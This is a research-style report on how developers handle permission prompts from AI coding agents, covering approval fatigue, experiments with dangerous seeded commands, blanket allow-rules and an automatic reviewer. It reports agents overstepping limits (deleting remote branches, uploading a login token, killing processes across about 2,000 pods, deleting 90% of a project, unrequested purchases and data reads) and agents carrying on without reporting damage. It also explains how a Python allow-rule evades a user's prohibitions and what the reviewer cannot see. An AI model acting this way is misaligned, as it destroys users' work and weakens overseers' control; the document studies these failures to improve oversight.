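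The condition also shows the value of a clearer prompt. Microsoft's laboratory study measured whether people could explain a prompt, not whether they could spot a bad one, but its two results can serve as rough values for *d*. With *d* at 0.13, the loss would have to exceed about $2,560 for reading to be worthwhile, compared with about $400 at 0.83. If nothing in the prompt could reveal the danger, *d* is zero and reading is never worthwhile.

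People can glance at a prompt instead of reading it in full or skipping it. A one-second glance costs the developer less than two cents. Even if it reveals only one danger in five, it is worthwhile whenever the loss would exceed about $83. A sensible person might therefore glance at every prompt and read only those that look unusual. But this works only if they notice the unusual prompts, and habituation weakens that response, so they may be carrying out a reasonable policy badly by the fortieth prompt.

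The calculation changes when someone else bears some or all of the loss. If the approver bears a share *s* of it, reading is financially worthwhile for them only when *b* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *k*. In the example above, an approver who bears a tenth of the loss has no financial reason to read until the total loss exceeds about $6,667. For losses between about $667 and $6,667, reading is worthwhile overall but not for the approver. An approver who bears none of the loss never has a financial reason to read, however great the danger.

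Herley gives online banking as an example. American banks usually refund stolen money, and federal rules limit a customer's losses if they report the theft promptly. Users still spend time sorting out the fraud, but they have little reason to work hard to prevent it when the bank bears most of the loss.

At work, an employer usually bears most of the loss from a bad approval, but it also pays for the time spent reading. An employee may instead weigh the risk of blame against the pressure of a deadline, and neither depends much on the $667 threshold. An employer that wants prompts read could give people time to read them. Threatening to punish bad approvals would raise the employee's share of the loss, but it would not help if the prompts lacked the information needed to spot a problem.

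Herley's argument relies on averages, but a person deciding about one prompt may have reason to think it riskier than most. It also treats the rate of attacks as fixed, even though attackers who learn that people approve a certain kind of request have a reason to send more of them. Users might keep approving those requests without reading them long after reading had become worthwhile, because they would still be relying on the old rate of attacks.

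### Why careful readers miss rare dangers

When bad requests are rare, even people who read every request may catch a smaller share of them. Reading usually provides only a clue, such as an unfamiliar web address, that also appears in some harmless requests. The rarer bad requests are, the less reason a reader has to reject a request because of that clue.

Let *R* be how many times more often the clue appears in bad requests than in harmless ones, and let *H* be the cost of refusing a harmless request. The reader should refuse when

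*R* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*H* / *L*)

Suppose a wrong refusal costs $2 in lost time and a wrong approval costs $600. If 1 request in 10 is bad, refusing is worthwhile when a clue is more than 0.03 times as common in bad requests as in harmless ones, so even a faint suspicion justifies it. The threshold rises to about 3.3 if 1 request in 1,000 is bad, and to about 33 if 1 in 10,000 is. At that last rate, a careful reader would be right to approve a request with a clue twenty times as common in bad requests as in harmless ones, and some requests approved on that basis would be bad.

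Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rays of suitcases, when targets are rare. This is known as the prevalence effect. In permission prompts, it would look much like approval fatigue, because a person who learned during a session that bad requests were rare would begin to approve a larger share of them. Rest would not restore the catch rate, since the person would still believe that bad requests were rare.

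### Is it tiredness?

Farronato and colleagues found that showing people consent banners more often had no significant effect on their choices. During the week of ordinary browsing in their experiment, half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour. They were testing the idea, which many writers assume, that people accept because they are worn out by decisions. Utz and colleagues, for example, describe website visitors as fatigued by the spread of consent notices.

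This result counts against mental depletion, which should increase with the number of decisions, and against cognitive overload, at least at this pace. But a banner every ten minutes is much less demanding than forty permission prompts in an hour, and choosing a cookie setting takes little thought. A person with a settled view on cookies might also give the same answer however tired they were. The result does not rule out habituation, because participants had probably seen so many banners before the experiment that a few more or fewer made no difference.

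Microsoft's figures are also hard to explain by tiredness alone. Between the original version of Vista and Service Pack 1, the share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%, yet the approval rate rose slightly. If the number of prompts had been the main cause, people should have become more selective. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mix of programs also changed and users had had longer to form a habit.

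Steering has the strongest support of these explanations, because acceptance changed when researchers changed a dialog's design. Habit plausibly explains why people accept dialogs that resemble licence agreements, but they would also accept them if they believed they had no choice. Herley's argument shows that skipping a prompt can be reasonable, but not that people skip prompts for that reason. Tiredness has the weakest support, because the one experiment that varied how often people had to decide found no effect.

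## What do the permission prompts of AI agents show?

A prompt to run a destructive command usually has a correct answer, unlike a cookie banner, so researchers can directly measure how often people refuse when they should. In 2026, Anthropic showed a dangerous command to more than a thousand paid testers, and only about one in seven refused it. In other experiments that year, people refused more than half of the requests they should have refused, so the circumstances of a prompt seem to matter a great deal.

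### What a coding agent asks permission for

In Claude Code's Manual mode, one instruction from the developer can lead to many requests to run commands or edit files. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports figures from the security company BeyondTrust, which monitored coding agents on its customers' computers for four weeks. The agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 instructions, or nearly ten per instruction. Not every command would have caused a prompt, because users can approve some kinds of command in advance.

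The prompt often shows the raw command. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players take the developer's role and approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. A log of the agent's recent activity appears just above the prompt. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send passwords to a stranger.

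Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The game's log showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed the three threats concealed behind script names like this 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran hostile code. The information was on the screen in every case, so many players seem to have judged the command by its name.

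Developers also check the code an agent produces, usually by reading a *diff*, which shows line by line what has changed. This check misses many harmful actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the finished code. In Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a project from a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. A diff of the finished code would probably have shown none of these actions.

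The two checks also require different kinds of judgement. A reviewer reading a diff evaluates changes that have already been made and can come back to them later, while a developer answering a permission prompt has to predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they thought it was a coding study and didn't know it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers seeded a test prompt by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

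Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. Testers and the reviewer both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
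| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check on the automatic reviewer would have made almost no difference. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

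The table covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 1,053. A fair comparison also needs to count how many harmless commands the testers and the automatic reviewer would each have blocked. Anthropic had earlier tested its automatic reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

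In this study, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The testers' catch rate started far below that of the students who installed phone apps in the experiment by Vance and colleagues, but it may have fallen at a similar pace. A drop from 17% to 5% divides the odds of refusal by about 3.9. Over fifty prompts, the logarithm of the odds falls by an average of 0.027 per prompt, the same as the students' figure for warnings with a fixed design. The exact match is partly luck, since "early" and "fifty or more" are only rough positions. The similarity still suggests that repetition had about the same effect in both studies and that something else explains the testers' low start.

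Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and it matters how the researchers chose where in the session to place it. Anthropic says only that the command came "partway through" the session, not whether the researchers randomized its position. If it appeared after a fixed amount of time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the group that saw it after many prompts would have contained more people who were careless from the start.

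A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose some testers are readers, who catch 40% of dangerous commands, the others are clickers, who catch 2%, and nobody's catch rate changes during the session. If readers make up 40% of the people tested early and 8% of those tested late, the catch rate falls from about 17% to about 5%. This matches the published figures without any approval fatigue. Randomizing when in the session each person is tested would largely rule out this explanation.

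The testers were also not working on their own code, and an approval could not have damaged anything they cared about. Some may have recognized the danger and decided that it did not matter in a test environment, so developers working on their own projects might do better. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because the stakes were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first, although testers may have grown surer during the session that nothing bad would happen.

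Other features of the study should have helped the testers. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than `npm run analyze`. How much the testers knew about commands is less certain, because Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in a chart caption. The company also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making its automatic reviewer the default.

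### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. The increase could mean that users had become less careful, that newer models attempted fewer actions worth refusing, or that the most cautious users had begun to work differently.

A high approval rate alone cannot show whether users read the prompts, but the 3% they refuse are more informative when combined with the experiment. Suppose real users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and refuse nothing else. Dangerous commands would then have to make up 22% of all prompts to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is hard to believe. Either real users catch a far larger share of dangerous commands than the testers did, or most of their refusals have nothing to do with danger.

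The survey by Wu and colleagues makes the second possibility plausible. When asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% of the 203 developers said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many people who click "deny" may simply want the agent to do something else.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it begins work, about thirteen times the rate for commands. More careful reading may not explain all of this gap, because users have many more reasons to reject a plan, such as a missing step or a clumsy approach, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. Plans also appear less often than commands and are written in ordinary language.

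Still, users reject two plans in five, so they have not stopped judging what the agent proposes. If a general automation bias explained the 97%, users should accept plans about as often as commands, since the same agent proposes both. Mental depletion does not easily explain the difference either, because a plan takes more effort to judge than a command. Habituation and habit fit better, since users see the short, identical command prompts dozens of times a day. A deliberate choice to spend effort on plans, where reading often changes the outcome, also fits better.

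### When users write the rules

A user could also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each spent a few minutes supervising a simulated assistant as it handled a day's email, travel and shopping.

The assistant took 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant wanted to do the following:

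- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- read the user's bank transactions
- read the user's private messages

Every prompt described the action in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants saw the tool's technical name only if they opened an information box.

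Yan compared three designs. With per-action approval, people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automated review, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third design, people first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

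| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who wrote their own rules had the least protection. Yan estimates that these rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for differences between actions and for their order. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group late in the study, which weakens the random assignment. In the original sample, the gap with per-action approval was larger, at 25 points.

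The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so choosing "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know what the assistant would request later, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious option. It protected them only if they denied the request when the prompt appeared.

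This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. People who chose "never" stopped seeing prompts for actions they would probably have refused, but this selection can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if the group had refused every action blocked by a "never" rule and approved every action covered by an "allow" rule, its approval rate would have been 60%, still 20 points above that of the people who answered every prompt.

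Approval fatigue does not explain it either, since the group that set its own rules saw about seven fewer prompts than the per-action group and still approved more. The group with automated review saw only ten prompts, seven of them for overreach, and had been told the assistant would ask when unsure. That group did no better than the one that answered all 18. People who have set rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

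In Yan's experiment, overreach meant any action the user had not asked for, so not every approval of it was a mistake. Someone might be glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. In the per-action group, 88% approved that call, while only 21% approved the public post. Excluding the call lowers the group's approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%.

Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them what the assistant should do in several situations, including some that closely matched the later overreach. In the group with its own rules, participants who had answered "never" later received 56 prompts for the matching actions and approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the prompts were a poor way of holding people to their stated limits.

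### Why the catch rates differ so much

The people who answered every prompt in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of the overreach, more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. This gap is surprising because Anthropic's testers presumably knew more about software, and their test command was clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach in Yan's experiment was almost welcome. Two other experiments help narrow down the reasons for the gap.

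| Study | Share of prompts to refuse | What people knew | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, phone apps | 37% | Which four permissions to refuse | 87% at the start |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | That some commands were threats | 66% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 39% | That they were supervising an assistant | 60% |
| Anthropic, coding sessions | One prompt per session | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 14% |

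People who are looking for a dangerous command can usually recognize a blatant one, even in raw text. The game showed players commands, as Anthropic's prompts did, and Wauters reports that across 409,000 decisions the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. Yan's prompts used plain language, but that difference cannot be the main reason that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they were shown.

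Plain language may still help people tell good requests from bad ones. Yan's per-action group let 94% of the required actions through while blocking 60% of the overreach. The game's players were much less precise. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which routinely clears out old build files, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to an internal package source 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game's high catch rate therefore came partly from general suspicion, which would disrupt real work.

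Bad requests were common in the three studies with high catch rates. Anthropic's study had one bad request per session, so the rare-target effect would have lowered the catch rate even among people who read every prompt. Players of the game also knew they were looking for threats. A developer who is told that a third of the commands are attacks will read differently from one who has seen only harmless commands.

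Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish a piece of programming, and each prompt held them up, as it does real developers. Players of the game only approved or denied commands. Yan's participants had little else to do, and those in the per-action group spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt. Anthropic's study is therefore the most realistic of the four in this respect, though its stakes were artificial.

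No one has yet varied these conditions separately. An experiment could keep the commands and the programming task the same and change only how many requests are dangerous or what the testers know about them. Expecting danger plausibly accounts for much of the difference, but we can't say how much without such an experiment.

The game offers only weak evidence on fatigue. Wauters found that players missed fewer threats after the first few commands but more towards the end, whatever the length of the game. The players were under time pressure, so the late mistakes may have come from hurrying. They had also chosen to play a game about security, so they may not resemble other developers.

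### What developers say about their own approvals

The experiments used artificial tasks, while surveys cover developers' real work but depend on people knowing how carefully they read. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

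Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were not much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. A general lack of diligence doesn't explain this, since these developers were careful with code. They may see the code as the product they are responsible for and the prompts as interruptions to their work.

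Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve without scrutiny actions that read sensitive files, accessed private data, changed production settings or ran destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey cannot show that reading diffs makes people more careful, since cautious people may be more likely to read them.

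Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Experienced developers may pay less attention to the prompts because they watch the agent's work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This would help them stop a slow mistake but not a command that does its damage in a second.

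Approving an action without close review can be sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A command like `git status`, for example, doesn't need close review. They asked about broad types of action, so the answers don't show whether a developer approves only harmless requests without close review or approves everything that way. They also did not ask how many prompts people had seen, and they leave it to future studies to test whether people review less carefully as prompts accumulate.

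*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Many checked only part of the prompt, with 32% looking at the name of the file involved and 25% focusing on the command or title. One interviewee who was quite concerned about permissions at first said, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring."

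About 77% of people in this survey also said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This works only if they notice the risky requests, and Anthropic's testers seem to have missed even clearly dangerous ones.

Nearly half of the practitioners say they read requests carefully, yet only one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. The two groups are different, and developers may take more care with their own code. People may also misjudge their own attention. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several did not realize they had stopped checking until something went wrong. One said an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

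Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants easily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. The experiment tested how people check finished work rather than permission prompts, but a dangerous command is also a silent fault when the prompt appears, because nothing has failed yet. If people feel just as confident when they miss something, more of them have probably become less careful than the 33.6% who say so.

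### Does rising approval mean falling attention?

Code review records let researchers follow the same people over time without relying on self-reports. On the website GitHub, an agent can submit a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project that people usually review before accepting. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025.

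Yu and colleagues put each reviewer's reviews in chronological order and divided them into ten equal parts. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These rates add up to much less than 100% because many reviews contain only comments. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between their earlier and later reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

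The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it got better. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality.

The main evidence for habituation is that reviewers commented less as well as approving more often. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect the code just as deeply. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

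But better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Justified trust should also reduce inspection, because checking is worth less when faults are rarer. Part of the fall may simply reflect the higher share of approvals. The share of reviews that did not approve dropped from 72.1% to 57.6%, a fall of 20%. If people comment on specific lines only when they withhold approval, comments per review would also fall by 20%, close to the actual 22%, without anyone changing how they review. Some approvals do come with comments, so this effect is probably smaller in practice, and it cannot fully explain the 28% fall in words per review.

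If better agents were the whole explanation, approval should have depended on the date. In the study's statistical model, it depended more on how many agent reviews a person had already done. But for any one reviewer the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers might also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, in which case the code they received would have improved with their experience.

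Yu and colleagues also found that reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of people's own pull requests in January 2025 and 29.1% in June, while their approval of agents' pull requests rose. The researchers take this as evidence that reviewers had not become more lenient in general. It also counts against simple habituation, which spreads between things that look alike. Pull requests from people and agents appear on the same kind of page, so habituation should have made reviewers less attentive to both. Growing trust in agents, justified or not, fits the opposite trends better.

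The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may not have spent longer reading, since a pull request can sit in a queue for most of that time. A growing backlog might have led them to approve each request more quickly once they reached it, which would be neither habituation nor trust.

Counting the bugs that later appeared in approved changes would help to settle whether the reviewers' trust was justified. If it was, the number of bugs per approved change should have stayed level or fallen as reviewers approved more. The number should have risen if they had stopped looking, unless the agents were improving fast enough to offset the bugs that reviewers missed.

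## Why do users switch to blanket approval, and what follows?

Many users of coding agents have stopped answering prompts one at a time. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips almost all approval prompts. Some of these users were probably tired of prompts, and others wanted the agent to keep working while they were away. AI companies now offer an automatic reviewer as a safer alternative. It catches most obviously dangerous commands, but it often misjudges what a user meant to allow.

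### From one prompt to none

Users often switch to blanket approval from within a prompt, where many agents offer, besides "yes" and "no", an option to stop asking about similar commands. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a script of several commands, with an option to approve it and never ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed every later command that began with `sed -i`, whichever file it changed.

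Users can also write such permissions, called *allow-rules*, into a settings file. A narrow rule might cover only `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, while a broad one might cover every shell command.

A user can go further by changing the agent's mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes one mode of Claude Code that edits, moves and deletes files in the working folder without asking. Another, bypass mode, runs almost everything without asking. The first time someone starts it, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

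Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally prompts the user before running a command that would delete something like their home folder, and it blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. A recent version added a setting that removes this prompt, so a user can now turn off both the warning about bypass mode and the last prompt within it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's permissions, with no sound mechanism for narrowing them again. Users have an incentive to click "always allow" because it stops the annoying prompts immediately, while any harm from an overly broad rule comes later. With the prompts gone, nothing reminds users that the rule exists.

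A rule also stays in force after the user who created it has rested. In the five-day scanner study, attention to warnings partly recovered overnight. But a developer who allowed all Python commands at the end of a long day will see no Python prompts the next morning.

### Why permission to run Python covers nearly everything

The allow-rule `Bash(python:*)` lets Claude Code run any shell command that begins with `python`. The rule names a single program, but Python is an *interpreter*, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. For example, this command deletes a folder called "notes" and everything in it:

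`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('notes')"`

Other short scripts can read a password file, send its contents to a website, or run `git clean -fdx`, the command that destroyed the developer's notes in the opening example. The agent runs each one with a command that begins with `python`, so none of them causes a prompt. The agent can also save the script in a file first, which shortens the command to something like `python tidy.py`.

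A Python rule can also bypass the user's prohibitions. If someone forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, a Python script can still delete them with `os.remove`. Rules for Node, which runs JavaScript, have the same effect. The only remaining limits are those that the operating system or some other barrier places on the user's account.

Blanket approval rules are common. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another agent with no approval checks.

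Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had given the agent nearly unlimited permission. In the second, about half had, or 24% of all active users.

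In the same figures, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are better evidence of blanket approval, because the 62% includes people who only silenced prompts for a command like `npm test`. Some of those sessions may have been fairly safe, since Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the user's computer.

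### Why people want the prompts gone

Prompts interrupt the user and stop the agent until the user responds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent prompts mean a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away". A developer at the keyboard can answer in a few seconds. If the developer is in a meeting, the agent waits until the meeting ends, and an agent that stops for permission at midnight may do nothing until morning. Running several agents at once causes similar delays, because one agent waits while the developer deals with another.

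Some users turn prompts off because nobody will be there to answer them. They may have no approval fatigue at all, and a prompt that held their attention better would not change their decision.

Employers may add to the pressure. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode so that finished code is ready for review by morning. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. They may have been more productive to begin with, and more pull requests may not mean more useful work. But a manager who counts pull requests gives developers a reason to avoid anything that slows the agent down.

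Approval fatigue can also make turning prompts off a reasonable choice. Suppose each prompt interrupts a developer for five seconds, which costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad and a bad action costs $600, a developer who catches 60% of bad actions saves an average of 36 cents per prompt. If the developer catches only 5%, the savings fall to 3 cents, less than the cost of the interruption. Developers who know they have stopped reading the prompts therefore have little reason to keep clicking, although the agent still needs another check.

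### What goes wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness that had not yet caused known damage. The researchers linked 105 reports to failures of human review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not contain enough information for a good decision.

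In 40% of the harm or attack cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the files, the user permanently lost some or all of them. Agents were also poor at reporting what they had done. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor described turning off its file-deletion protection so that it could do one cleanup of duplicate files. The protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

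The study cannot show how much blanket approval increases the risk, because nobody publicly reports sessions where nothing went wrong. Automatic approval played a part in about 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that later started in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that blanket approval is far more dangerous than prompts. That would make sense if people who answered prompts were approving nearly everything anyway, or if people mostly turned prompts off where little could go wrong.

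### Do experienced users supervise better?

Users may also be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

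Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

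Users who switch to blanket approval would probably interrupt the agent more often even if they didn't supervise it more closely, because they can no longer correct it by clicking "deny". Suppose a turn contains three prompts and the user refuses 3% of prompts. The user then refuses something in about 9% of turns. Without prompts, the user would need to interrupt in an additional 9% of turns to correct the agent as often as before.

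The figures also do not show whether the users who approve everything are the ones who interrupt, or whether they interrupt before any damage is done. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers step in more often because an agent has misunderstood the task than because it is about to do something risky. Anthropic's study is therefore good evidence that experienced users still steer their agents, but weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. The evidence is even weaker for work that runs overnight, when users are asleep and cannot interrupt.

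### How the automatic reviewer works

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle course between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic describes a sequence of checks, and only some actions pass through all of them:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules and lets through tools that only read or search files. It sets aside broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, until the user leaves auto mode.
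2. It allows file edits inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Some sensitive files, such as Git's own records, still require review.
3. It sends most other actions to a separate model, which acts as a fast filter. The model answers only "yes" or "no", and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
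5. If the model still blocks the action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason so that it can look for a safer way to proceed. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The explanations might persuade the reviewer to allow something dangerous, and the results might include a web page with hostile instructions. But this also means that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

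Auto mode also has to handle unattended runs, where no user is available to approve actions. Claude Code originally ended the run after too many blocked actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested its two-stage filter on 10,000 real actions in March 2026. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second stage, which uses more reasoning, cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more bad actions through. In a separate set of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

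With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the examples from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, missing 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. An earlier approval of a similar action could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change that reduced these misses had drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

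In August, the reviewer caught 89% of the commands that most of Anthropic's paid testers approved. This does not necessarily mean the reviewer had improved, because those commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 earlier actions were real attempts to be helpful that had gone too far.

Anthropic also describes real incidents that the reviewer stopped. During one long session at the company, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 *pods*, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. It had also prepared deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. The tester results make it unlikely that a developer who had been approving prompts for hours would have caught them.

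Anthropic compared the modes in ordinary use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

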